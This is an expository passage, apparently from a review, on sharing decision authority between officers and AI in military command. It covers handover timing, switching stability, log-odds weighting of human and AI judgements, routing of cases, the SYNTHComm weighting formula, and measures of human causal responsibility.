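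Hussein and Abbass list returning automated tasks to people as an open design question. They warn that automating a demanding, fast-changing task relieves the operator at first, but that the difficulty of catching up later can cancel the benefit. Automated cars raise the same concern. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews studies of takeover time (how long the driver needs) and the time budget (how long the driver has). It relates these to the outcome only qualitatively, as a starting point for research on how large a budget is enough. Designers of command systems therefore can't simply adopt a safe number of seconds from research on cars.

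Another approach is to have the system do something tolerable while the human catches up. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) includes a small, five-session study of remote ship operators between an alert and their override. The hazard was a flag warning of divers, and the system selected a fallback manoeuvre that the operators could see on their displays. A ship can usually slow down or keep clear, but it is less obvious what a weapon should do in the meantime.

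The model in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) assigns a penalty to each handover of control. When the human has control, it passes to the AI only if both agree. When the AI has control, the human can override it, but the model assumes that an override happens only with some probability p, which is lower for a tired or very trusting operator. Overriding is worthwhile only if the gain from human control is greater than the handover penalty divided by p. If the penalty is 2 units, the gain must exceed 2.5 for an attentive operator with p = 0.8 and 10 for an inattentive one with p = 0.2. The AI can also ask the human to take over. A request makes the transfer certain but adds a further penalty, so it makes most sense when the operator is unlikely to step in unprompted.

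In a simulation of a drone holding its altitude, this rule led to a lower penalty than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan have not yet fitted p to real operators. Using the rule in military command would also require a penalty for a mistaken strike, which is much harder to set than the penalty for drifting a few metres off altitude.

### Switching back and forth

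Handovers also cause trouble when they come too often. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, had 12 volunteers guide a robot through offices in a mock search for victims. Runs averaged 9.08 switches when only the human could turn the autonomy on and off, and 15.08 when the software could too. The software made 3.42 of those 15.08 switches, so people also switched more, apparently because they kept taking control back.

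The extra switching brought no clear benefit. Runs averaged 328 seconds when only the human could switch, 350 when both the human and the software could, and 366 when people drove entirely by hand. Only the difference between the fastest and the slowest was statistically reliable. Runs also took longer when the software switched more often. In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot, the same researchers found that letting both switch improved performance.

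The conflicts arose because the software compared the robot's progress with an ideal path. When an operator moved closer to read a hazard sign, or struggled through a narrow gap, the software counted this as poor performance and took over. The operator, who hadn't finished, then took control back. After each switch the software had to wait a couple of seconds before switching again, but that didn't prevent the conflicts, which probably play out over several seconds. A performance trigger could similarly count it as poor performance when a commander spends an extra minute on the images of the village.

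Simple noise can also cause rapid switching. Suppose the ship's system moves from level 5 to level 6 when the estimated time to impact falls below 30 seconds. Successive estimates of 31, 29, 31 and 28 seconds would change the level three times, and the meaning of silence with it. Engineers have several remedies:

- **Separate thresholds**, which engineers call hysteresis. The system moves to level 6 below 30 seconds but returns to level 5 only above 45.
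- **A minimum dwell time.** After any change, the level stays put for a set period. If the period is too short, as *Adaptive Control* (2024) explains, the system still switches too often and may become unstable. If it is too long, the system responds slowly.
- **A safe default.** The system falls back to a chosen level when it is in doubt. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) combines this with a delay: a learned controller gives way to a risk-reducing one and regains control only after the risk has been acceptable for a set number of seconds.

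Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, show why rapid switching is more than a nuisance. Two modes can each be stable while fast switching between them makes the whole system unstable, so tests of each level separately would miss the fault. They derive a dwell time that is long enough to guarantee stability:

dwell time > ln ν / (γ − βτ)

Here γ is how fast a disturbance dies away within a mode, ν limits how much one switch can magnify it, and βτ is the loss caused by a delay τ. In the simulated example without delay, the formula gives a required dwell time of 1.30 seconds, and the system became unstable below about 1.2 seconds. If delay cancelled half of γ, the required dwell time would double to 2.6 seconds. The system should therefore switch less often when communications or AI reasoning are slow. A headquarters isn't a simple control loop, so the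 formula shows the direction of the effect but not how many seconds a headquarters should wait between switches.

The delay also has to suit what the human is doing. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (2015) reduced jitter between human and machine with a filter whose time constant was 0.08 seconds, just under that of a human reflex. That is reasonable for a hand on a control stick. In the robot search, even a couple of seconds was too short, and an officer reading an intelligence file would need minutes.

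A safe default works well when everyone agrees which level is safe. For the vehicles near the village, it is level 5. For the ship, falling back to level 5 means the missile hits if nobody answers. But if a dwell time keeps the ship at level 6 after the missiles are gone, and the software mistakes an airliner for another missile, the ship will fire unless someone stops it.

### High risk and little time

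Published rules for adjusting autonomy can conflict when a decision is both high-risk and urgent. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose SYNTHComm, a command model in which autonomy varies with mission and risk. High-risk situations require deeper human involvement, while time-sensitive operations can use more autonomy with safeguards. Both rules are sensible, but they conflict if a ship detects a contact 40 seconds away that could be a missile or an airliner. The captain would decide under the risk rule, but the system would decide under the time rule. Annett and Giordano don't state which rule takes priority. They also call for mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, but these only work if someone can respond in time.

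Other proposals also leave the factors unranked, or prioritize them in opposite ways. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) proposes that authority change with tempo, uncertainty and escalation risk, but doesn't rank them. Hussein and Abbass describe a mixed scheme that prioritizes time, because the system chooses the level when time is very short. The equation from Maathuis and Cools omits time, so uncertainty counts against the AI's authority however little time remains.

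This is difficult partly because "risk" covers both the danger to the ship and the danger to anyone in the aircraft, and on the *Vincennes* both were high. Designers can reduce the problem by narrowing the rule about time, for instance by allowing level 6 only against contacts that fly faster than any airliner. Firing at slower missiles would then still need human approval. Designers can also let the AI gain authority when time is short only over actions that do little harm if the contact turns out to be civilian, such as jamming or launching decoys, and leave the decision to fire to a human. This seems the better approach, because the authority levels already apply task by task and the captain gains some seconds to think. But if the decoys fail, the captain has even less time to decide.

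## How can human and AI judgements be given numerical weights?

An authority level determines who may fire, but not what to believe when the officer and the software disagree. Suppose the software labels a truck near the village as a rocket launcher and the officer thinks it is a farm vehicle. A common proposal is to weight the two judgements and act on the result. But "decision weighting" can mean three different things, and a weight that makes sense for one can be meaningless for the others.

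An evidence weight is how strongly one judge's opinion moves the estimate of what is true, so a judge who is usually right about trucks should have a large one. A value weight is how heavily a kind of error, such as striking civilians, counts in the choice. Being good at recognising trucks doesn't qualify anyone to set it. A decision right, such as the commander's power to veto a strike, holds whatever the estimate is. It doesn't fit into a weighted sum, because a veto would need an infinite weight that counts only against striking.

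A junior image analyst may have the largest evidence weight even though the decision right belongs to a commander who can't read a satellite image. *Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an Australian Army journal article, makes similar distinctions. It treats getting teammates to share estimates and getting them to share goals as separate engineering problems. It would also let some machines exercise control but reserve command for humans.

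A designer's proposal to "give the AI 70% of the weight" is ambiguous. It could mean trusting the AI's identification of a truck, accepting its trade-off between civilian harm and military gain, or letting it act alone in 70% of cases. Good test results on truck recognition support only the first.

### Adding up two opinions

Evidence weights have a standard formula. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit it to Nitzan and Paroush, who showed in 1982 that a group voting on a yes-or-no question is most likely to be right if each judge's vote has the weight

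weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the judge's chance of being right. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds that the judge is right, so the weight is called the log-odds.

The truck example shows where these weights come from. Suppose the truck is initially as likely to be military as civilian, the AI is right 95% of the time and the officer is right 80% of the time. The AI will report "military" 95 times in 100 if the truck is military, but only 5 times in 100 if it is civilian. Its report is therefore 19 times as likely if the truck is military, and multiplies the odds by 19. The officer's judgement of "civilian" is 4 times as likely if the truck is civilian, so it divides the odds by 4. The resulting odds are 4.75 to 1, or an 82.6% chance that the truck is military. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the AI's weight is ln 19 = 2.94, the officer's is ln 4 = 1.39, and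 the difference is 1.56 in favour of "military".

A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

In a yes-or-no vote between two judges, the one with more weight always decides the verdict. The officer therefore can't change it, and the pair is right 95% of the time, the same as the AI alone. Adding a second, equally accurate officer wouldn't help, because the two officers' combined weight would be 2.77, still less than the AI's weight. Three officers who agreed would have a combined weight of 4.16 and could overrule the AI, provided they had reached their judgements independently.

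The officer can also change the outcome if the vote records how sure each judge is. An officer who is 99% sure that the truck belongs to a farmer gets a weight of 4.60, more than the AI's 2.94, and the chance that the truck is military drops to 16%. But this only works if officers who say "99%" are right 99 times in 100. If they are right 90 times, the proper weight is 2.20 and the AI's judgement should have prevailed.

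People are often poor at this kind of self-assessment. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) avoids the problem by taking a confidence score from the model but only a plain label from the human. The human's past record then shows how much each label is worth. Suppose our 80% officer correctly labels 90% of military trucks but only 70% of civilian ones. The AI puts the chance that this truck is military at 80%:

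- If the officer says "civilian", the two possibilities score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for military and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 for civilian, which makes the chance that it is military 36%.
- If the officer says "military", they score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, which makes it 92%.

This officer's judgement of "civilian" is stronger evidence than their judgement of "military", but a single accuracy figure of 80% does not show this difference. On two sets of everyday images, combining human and model judgements in this way was more accurate than using either alone, even when the model was less accurate than the human.

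The log-odds rule also assumes even odds at the start. Berend and Kontorovich consider this a minor restriction because the true odds are easy to estimate from data. That is reasonable for a steady stream of similar cases, but in war the mix of cases can change overnight. For the Patriots in 2003, the ratio was one enemy missile to 4,000 friendly aircraft. If our AI and our officer had both judged a target to be a missile, the odds would have risen by a factor of 76, to only about 1 to 53, and their shared verdict would still have been wrong about 98% of the time.

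The accuracies also have to be estimated. If an AI identified 20 trucks out of 20 correctly in an exercise, the formula gives it an infinite weight and nobody can overrule it. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record reduces the weight to a more sensible 3.04. For very small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a more cautious rule that uses p − ½ as the weight. Our AI would get 0.45 and the officer 0.30, a much narrower gap, but the rule makes poor use of a judge who really is outstanding.

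### From belief to action

An 82.6% chance that the truck is military doesn't settle whether to strike it. That depends on the value weights. Say a missed strike costs 1 unit and a wrongful strike costs r units. If p is the chance that the truck is military, striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × r, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × 1. Striking is the cheaper choice only if

p > r / (1 + r)

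If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the probability threshold for striking is 20/21, or 95.2%. In log-odds the threshold is ln r, where r is that ratio (here 20), so it can be compared directly with the evidence weights.

| Cost of a wrongful strike relative to a missed one | Strike only above | Log-odds needed | AI "military", officer "civilian" (1.56) | AI "military", no officer (2.94) | Both "military" (4.33) |
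| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| 4 | 80% | 1.39 | Strike | Strike | Strike |
| 10 | 90.9% | 2.30 | Hold | Strike | Strike |
| 20 | 95.2% | 3.00 | Hold | Hold | Strike |
| 100 | 99.0% | 4.61 | Hold | Hold | Hold |

The officer could never win the vote, which treated a wrongful strike and a missed one as equally bad (the top row). Once a wrongful strike counts more than 4.75 times as much as a missed one, the officer's objection is enough to stop the strike. At 20 times, the AI's recommendation is not quite enough by itself, and the strike needs the officer's agreement. At 100 times, even a recommendation from both is not enough, and somebody has to find more evidence. The officer's evidence weight is 1.39 throughout, so the change comes entirely from the value weight.

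The same arithmetic also gives the cost ratio implied by an existing cut-off. If software forwards only targets above 90% confidence, and its confidence scores are accurate, the ratio is 9 to 1, which means that forwarding a false target counts as nine times as bad as missing a real one. Whoever chose the cut-off made a judgement about the worth of civilian lives, perhaps while thinking only about how many alerts the analysts could handle.

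For the ship, r may be close to 1, because a missile that gets through could kill as many people as an airliner carries. That lowers the threshold to about 50%, which makes the starting odds very important. But the formula considers only two options, although a commander can often wait ten minutes and send another drone. It also gives each type of error a fixed weight, although wrongly striking a full bus is much worse than wrongly striking an empty truck. And a commander can't make an attack lawful by choosing a low r. The formula is mainly useful for making people state the trade-off so that others can object to it.

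### When the officer has already seen the answer

Both calculations assume that the officer and the AI make unrelated mistakes. In most command systems, the officer sees the AI's answer before giving an opinion, so their mistakes are related.

Suppose an officer copies the AI's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently with 80% accuracy. When the AI reports "military", this officer agrees in 90% of cases if the truck is military (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) and in 60% if it is civilian (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). The officer's agreement multiplies the odds that the truck is military by only 1.5, whereas a fully independent officer's agreement would multiply them by 4. After both say "military", the true odds are 28.5 to 1, which means a 3.4% chance of a wrongful strike.

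The formula would get this badly wrong, because copying a good AI improves the officer's record. This officer is now right 87.5% of the time, which raises their weight from 1.39 to 1.95. The formula therefore gives odds of 133 to 1 and a 0.7% chance of error, less than a quarter of the real figure. If the officer copied every answer, the formula would count the same opinion twice and give odds of 361 to 1 when the true odds are 19 to 1. At a cost ratio of 20, that strike would go ahead on evidence below the threshold.

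The half-copying officer's disagreement keeps its full value, because the officer objects in 10% of cases if the truck is military and 40% if it is civilian. An objection therefore still divides the odds that the truck is military by 4. A system that combined the two judgements properly would give this officer's "no" more than three times the weight of a "yes".

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 1,621 people who had received an AI's answer and explanation but couldn't question it. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people working alone, so human judgement was least useful as a check when the AI made mistakes.

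The simplest remedy is to have officers record their own view before the AI's answer appears, but this may take too long on a ship with 40 seconds left. Another approach is to measure the overlap and correct for it. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) uses a statistical model that estimates how strongly human and machine confidence are correlated. Fitting the model requires many cases with known answers, which a targeting headquarters may not have.

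Hiding the AI's answer doesn't make the judges fully independent either. If both look at the same satellite image, a good decoy can fool both. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses the method that combines a human's label with a model's probabilities. It proves that as the model approaches the best possible performance, the independence assumption fails and the combined probabilities become less accurate as statements of confidence. A plausible explanation is that two good judges mostly fail on the same hard cases. If so, replacing the AI with a better one could make an old weighting scheme more overconfident, so people would need to re-estimate the weights after every major software update.

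There is no perfect formula for weighting human and AI judgements. Nalisnick and colleagues cite a proof about fixed rules that merge judgements using only accurate confidence levels from two or more judges. It shows that, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same judge, no such rule can guarantee a result at least as good as the worst judge's.

### Sending each case to a human or an AI

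Another family of methods sends each case to either the human or the AI instead of merging their judgements. Nalisnick and colleagues give the best rule when all errors count equally, which is to send the case to the human if the human's chance of being right is higher than the AI's confidence in its best answer. For example, a snow-covered truck that the AI identifies with 70% confidence would go to an officer who is right about such images 80% of the time, while a truck in the open that the AI identifies with 95% confidence would stay with the AI.

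The router needs an estimate of how accurate the officer and the AI each are on each kind of case. It can learn from past images that officers do better in snow, but not that an officer has just heard by telephone that a farmer borrowed the truck, because the call isn't in its data. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the more the human's advantage comes from information the system can't observe, the less any router can identify the cases where the human is better. This is a problem for command, where such local knowledge is one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved. Letting officers take over cases that the router has given to the AI would partly address this, but they would have to notice those cases first.

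Routing decisions by accuracy can also go wrong when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose that in 100 cases the AI makes 5 mistakes, all wrongful strikes, and the officer makes 10, all missed strikes. The AI is more accurate, but if a wrongful strike is counted as 20 times as harmful as a missed one, the AI's mistakes add up to 100 units of harm and the officer's to 10.

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes applying routing to targeting. A controller would assign each target minimum, moderate or maximum human involvement, based on the AI's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, which the commander sets with a knob. People verify the output of every step at the maximum level, while at the minimum the AI does everything up to the final authorisation, which always stays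 with a human.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, a way of computing with categories that overlap. A risk tolerance of 33 out of 100 counts as half "low" and half "moderate", and an AI confidence of 66 as half "moderate" and half "high". Four rules therefore apply at once, one for each pairing, each with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each rule assigns a level of involvement, scored 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. Moderate confidence with moderate tolerance gives 0.5. Suppose the other three rules give 0, 0.5 and 1. The average is then 0.5, which lies between the cut-offs of 0.25 and 0.75, so the target gets moderate involvement. This method improves on a single cut-off because a tiny change in confidence no longer switches one rule for another, although it can still change the final level when the average is close to 0.25 or 0.75.

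This is one of the few military proposals specific enough to build and test, but Lowrance and colleagues leave the experiments to future work. Like any trigger based on confidence, theirs fails when the software is highly confident in a wrong answer. They give the example of a classifier trained on images of vehicles in the open in summer, which can misidentify a half-hidden vehicle in winter. If it made that mistake with high confidence, the image would get the fewest checks. The design also doesn't account for how good the available officers are, so a doubtful image goes to a human even if the human can't see any more in it than the software can.

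Under the cost formula, a commander who cares less about wrongful strikes acts on weaker evidence. In this design, that commander also sets human involvement lower, so fewer people review the target before the final decision and the evidence itself is weaker. This is partly rational, since a check is worth less when errors matter less to the commander. But Lowrance and colleagues partly justify skipping the earlier checks by pointing to the officer who makes the final decision, and at minimum involvement that officer receives a file that no human has examined.

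*Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of military, medical and driving applications by Chinese researchers, proposes a coarser division into three arrangements. Humans lead when a task is open-ended and very uncertain, machines lead when uncertainty is lower, and the two decide jointly, as equals, when their strengths complement each other. This division is easy to remember and fits the extremes well, but the truck by the village belongs in two categories, because the case is uncertain and the strengths are complementary. High uncertainty also isn't enough reason to prefer the human. If the AI is 60% sure about a dark, blurred image and the officer would be right 55% of the time, putting the officer in charge makes the identification slightly worse, and the sensible decision is probably to hold fire. Li and colleagues describe the field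 as being in its infancy and list dynamic task allocation among its unsolved problems.

### Do combinations beat the better partner?

The formulas describe what a well-designed pair could achieve, but experimental results are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results and found that human-AI combinations performed 0.23 standard deviations worse on average than whichever partner was better alone. Combinations did better than the human alone when the human was the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

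Most of those systems predated generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the exercise for generative AI, using a pipeline of AI agents to find, read and code the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. Human-AI combinations beat humans working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, they did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. So an AI usually helps the officer, but the pair still tends to do worse than the better of them would alone.

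Results varied very widely between the studies behind this average, and "better partner" is a demanding standard. It may be clear only afterwards who the better partner was, and a headquarters facing a new enemy won't have past results to judge by. The pooled scores also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they can't show whether a pair that makes slightly more errors overall makes fewer of the kind that kills civilians. Fewer of those errors could be reason enough to keep the officer.

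Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the log-odds arithmetic, in which a weaker judge's second opinion on the same question adds little. It also supports setting authority task by task. However, the finding is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

The design of the experiments may explain some of the poor results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the studies in the first review and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human-AI combinations did somewhat better in studies where participants were told how their decisions had turned out, although the evidence is tentative. Officers approving strikes may be more like the participants who got no feedback, because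 damage assessments arrive late and may never establish who was in the truck.

The most encouraging results come from letting people talk with the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two 2024 models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that conversation with Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 percentage points and conversation with GPT-4o raised it by 24. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't merely copying its answers.

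The people who received one-way advice also did better on average than either partner alone, but almost all of their gain came from deferring to the AI when it was right. They achieved only 21 to 38% of the gain possible from always picking the better answer. On the logical reasoning task, their advantage over the better partner didn't clearly extend beyond the questions in the study.

This is a reason for a command system to let the officer ask why the software classified the truck as a launcher, and what would change its estimate, instead of showing a label with a percentage. But the two sets of data involve different people, tasks and AI systems, so the conversation may not explain the whole difference. None of the participants was deciding about an attack. Conversation also takes time, so it suits the village example better than the ship example.

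### SYNTHComm's weighting function

SYNTHComm, the command model in which autonomy varies with mission and risk, has a very different kind of weighting formula. The early version had no formula. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) gave software more latitude in sorting sensor data but wanted "immediate human evaluation and approval" for designating and engaging targets. By the following May, they had moved towards building the commander's preferences into the software in advance. Their essay for Breaking Defense, *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), gives the formula meant to do this.

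It borrows from signal processing, in which engineers describe a signal as a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. An audio equaliser, for example, can turn down the treble and leave the bass alone. In SYNTHComm, A(f) is the AI agent's behaviour, sorted by how quickly each part of it changes. The slow components stand for lasting things such as the commander's intent, policy limits and long-term goals. The fast ones stand for reactions to local conditions. The weighting function W(f) sets how strongly each component comes through, depending on priorities, acceptable risk and conditions, and applying it to A(f) produces the governed behaviour S(f). The natural reading is a multiplication:

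S(f) = W(f) × A(f)

This makes good sense for a drone's flight path. Suppose the path has a slow drift of 10 kilometres towards the drone's patrol area and quick swerves of 400 metres. With W = 1 for slow movements and W = 0.25 for fast ones, the drone keeps the full drift but swerves by only 100 metres. An operator could set those two numbers and see how they change the path.

The formula is much harder to apply to a strike, because a decision to fire happens once and a single event has no particular frequency. Mathematically, a single spike contains all frequencies equally, so reducing the high ones spreads the spike out over time. That is fine for a click on a recording, but a missile launch can't be weakened and spread over an afternoon. A more charitable interpretation is that the formula governs a stream of decisions, such as how quickly the software may reorder its target list during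 a day. That could be useful in much the same way as a minimum dwell time between authority levels, although it still wouldn't determine whether the system should recommend the truck.

Speed is also a poor guide to which behaviour needs restraint. If a school bus pulls up beside the truck two seconds before launch, calling off the strike is a very fast reaction, so a filter that weakens fast reactions would weaken it. An outdated map that marks a clinic as a barracks is a slow component, so the filter would preserve it. W(f) can vary with context, so a designer could write exceptions for both cases, but those exceptions, rather than the frequencies, would then mostly determine what the filter restrains.

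The essay also defines S(f) in two ways. In the text, it is the system's realised behaviour, the output of the formula. In the figure caption, it stands for "supervisory constraints", a counterpart to the agent's autonomy A(f), with W(f) adjusting between them. Annett and Giordano don't explain the difference. The most likely reason for it is that the essay combines two ideas, filtering what an agent does and sharing influence between a supervisor and an agent. If W falls to zero in a filter, the agent does nothing, but in a sharing scheme either the supervisor or the agent takes over completely, and it matters a good deal which. Frequency also changes meaning, from how fast the behaviour varies (in the text) to how much the operational conditions vary (in the caption).

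W(f) also combines the three kinds of weight. Annett and Giordano use it to encode authority, which is a decision right, and mission priorities and acceptable risk, which are value weights. It also responds to operational conditions, which the system can know only through evidence. If a strike went wrong, an investigator looking at W(f) couldn't easily tell whether the software had misread the truck, undervalued the villagers or exceeded its permission.

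They are now extending the model with fuzzy logic, so that authority is a matter of degree and varies with context, confidence and risk. The controller from Lowrance and colleagues shows that such an extension needs defined inputs, overlapping categories, a rule for each combination and a way to turn the result into an action. The essay has none of these yet. Turning the result into an action is the hardest part for SYNTHComm, because an officer with 0.6 of the authority over a strike still has to know whether refusing will stop the launch.

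The essay reports no trial. Two journal papers followed in 2026. *AI Versus AI* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) presents SYNTHComm as a synthesis of human cognition and AI. In September, *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) applied it to the US Army's Military Decision-Making Process, the steps by which a staff turns a mission into orders. It defines complementary roles for commanders, staffs and AI systems at each stage. The National Defense University's notices present both papers as frameworks and mention no experiments.

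The closest thing to a test in army planning was an exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College, which didn't involve SYNTHComm. An article in Small Wars Journal describes how a staff of 14 students competed against two students who had a set of specialised AI agents. Their task was mission analysis, the second step of the same planning process. The AI was most useful for text-heavy work and for filling gaps in expertise, but people still had to check realism, produce the graphics and make the final judgement. Because there was only one small team on each side, the exercise can't separate the effect of the AI from that of the students.

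Explicit weights are nevertheless better suited to planning than to the moment of firing, because a planning staff has time to argue about them. Suppose the staff scores one plan 8 for speed and 4 for protecting civilians, and another 5 and 8. If speed counts double, the first plan wins by 20 to 18. If the two count equally, the second wins by 13 to 12. Changing the weight on speed is enough to change which plan wins, so a division of roles for planning has to specify who may set that weight and whether the commander sees both results.

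## How much of the decision does the human really make?

An authority level gives a person the power to decide, but it doesn't show how much that person changes the outcome. At level 5, an officer who approves all 200 strikes that the software proposes has the same authority as one who turns down 40 of them. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human in the loop may be "ornamental", because a rule that only requires a person doesn't account for how working with a machine steers that person's behaviour. Bode prefers to describe agency as distributed between people and machines, which is probably accurate but of little use to an auditor.

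*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of human responsibility that an auditor could calculate. The paper distinguishes role responsibility, the duties an operator must answer for, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to the outcome, and measures only causal responsibility.

### A measure of influence

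Suppose someone sees only the AI's output and tries to predict what will happen. If they can always predict it, the human adds nothing. If the AI's output doesn't help them at all, the human determines everything. The score is the share of the uncertainty that remains:

score = H(outcome, once the AI's output is known) / H(outcome)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, counted in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p,

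H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the outcome is certain.

Suppose the software recommends striking half of the trucks it examines and sparing the other half, and a reviewer reverses 10% of each kind of recommendation. Half of the trucks are still struck, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty is whether the reviewer will reverse it, which comes to 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.47 bits. The score is therefore 0.47. A reviewer who reverses 5% of recommendations scores 0.29, and one who reverses 1% scores 0.08.

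A score of 0.47 means that the AI's output removes 53% of the uncertainty about what will happen. It doesn't mean that the reviewer made 47% of the decisions, because the score rises steeply with the first few reversals.

Douer and Meyer then calculate the score for an ideal operator of a weapon that finds and classifies targets, one who is perfectly rational, knows how good the machine is and has some separate evidence. The score depends mainly on how well the operator and the machine can each tell targets from non-targets, which engineers call sensitivity. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's score drops below 20%, and at three times it is close to zero. If both are equally good, the score is 40–60%. If both are equally poor, it is 60–80%, because the machine's advice is less useful.

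The score also depends on whether the operator and the machine give errors the same weight. If they do, and the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator scores under 10%. The score rises to 40–50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ by more than a factor of ten, because advice based on different priorities is less useful to the operator.

This model can give the same score to a human in the loop, whose silence means refusal, and a human on the loop, whose silence means consent, because its formula leaves out time. That difference matters a great deal to an operator who has ten seconds to respond while a phone is ringing.

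### What the score misses

The score measures only a reviewer's influence, which can be careless or harmful, so random reversals raise it. A reviewer who rolls a ten-sided die and reverses the AI whenever it shows a one gets the same 0.47 as the reviewer above, and one who ignores the screen and tosses a coin gets the maximum score of 1. A reviewer who spends an hour on every file and agrees with a very good AI scores close to zero, as does one who agrees without opening them.

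The score also depends on which cases are counted. Suppose the software searches 1,000 sites and recommends attacking 100, and an officer refuses one of them. For those 100 sites, the AI's output is always "strike", so it can't help anyone predict the refusal, and the officer scores 1. Across all 1,000 sites, the officer scores about 0.02. A headquarters that calculated the score only from the recommended strikes it reviewed could therefore report full human responsibility even though the software made nearly all of the choices.

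The measure counts everything in the AI's output as the machine's contribution, including choices that people built into it. An engineer who set the ranking rules may have affected more strikes than any officer on duty, but the score does not count that influence as human.

Finally, the score is an average over many cases, so an investigator can't use it to determine how much one officer contributed to one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) proposes three measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction.

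### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested whether real people behave like the ideal operator. In the first experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors. They judged whether each rectangle they saw came from a group of mostly shorter ones (intact items) or mostly longer ones (defective items). A red or green square showed a classification system's answer. The two groups of rectangles overlapped, so an ideal observer would be right about 69% of the time in the version given to half of the students and about 87% of the time in the version given to the other half. Every student did 100 rounds with a system that was right 69% of the time and 100 rounds with one that was right 87% of the time.

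Afterwards, the students rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Student and system | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker student, weaker system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weaker student, stronger system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Stronger student, weaker system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Stronger student, stronger system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

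The predictions were fairly good except in the second row, where students should have left nearly everything to the system but kept relying on their own eyes. They overestimated their ability and did worse than the system would have done alone.

The second experiment gave 30 other students the harder task and two strong systems. One system repeated the conditions of the second row, and the result was almost the same, with 12% predicted and 43% measured. The other was set to miss as few defects as possible, even if it raised many false alarms. It flagged 80% of the items, and only about half of those were defective. The model predicted a score of 73%, meaning that people should rely much more on themselves, and they scored 85%. Felt responsibility rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

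In both experiments, people's sense of responsibility closely followed their measured responsibility. But the analysis suggests that this feeling depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. If the same is true in military command, telling officers that their software is excellent might make them feel less responsible, whatever they do with its advice.

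These were mostly engineering students who learned after every round whether they had been right, which officers who approve strikes rarely do.

### Automation bias in military tasks

A low score can't show whether a reviewer is careful, but researchers can test this in an experiment by giving the reviewer wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

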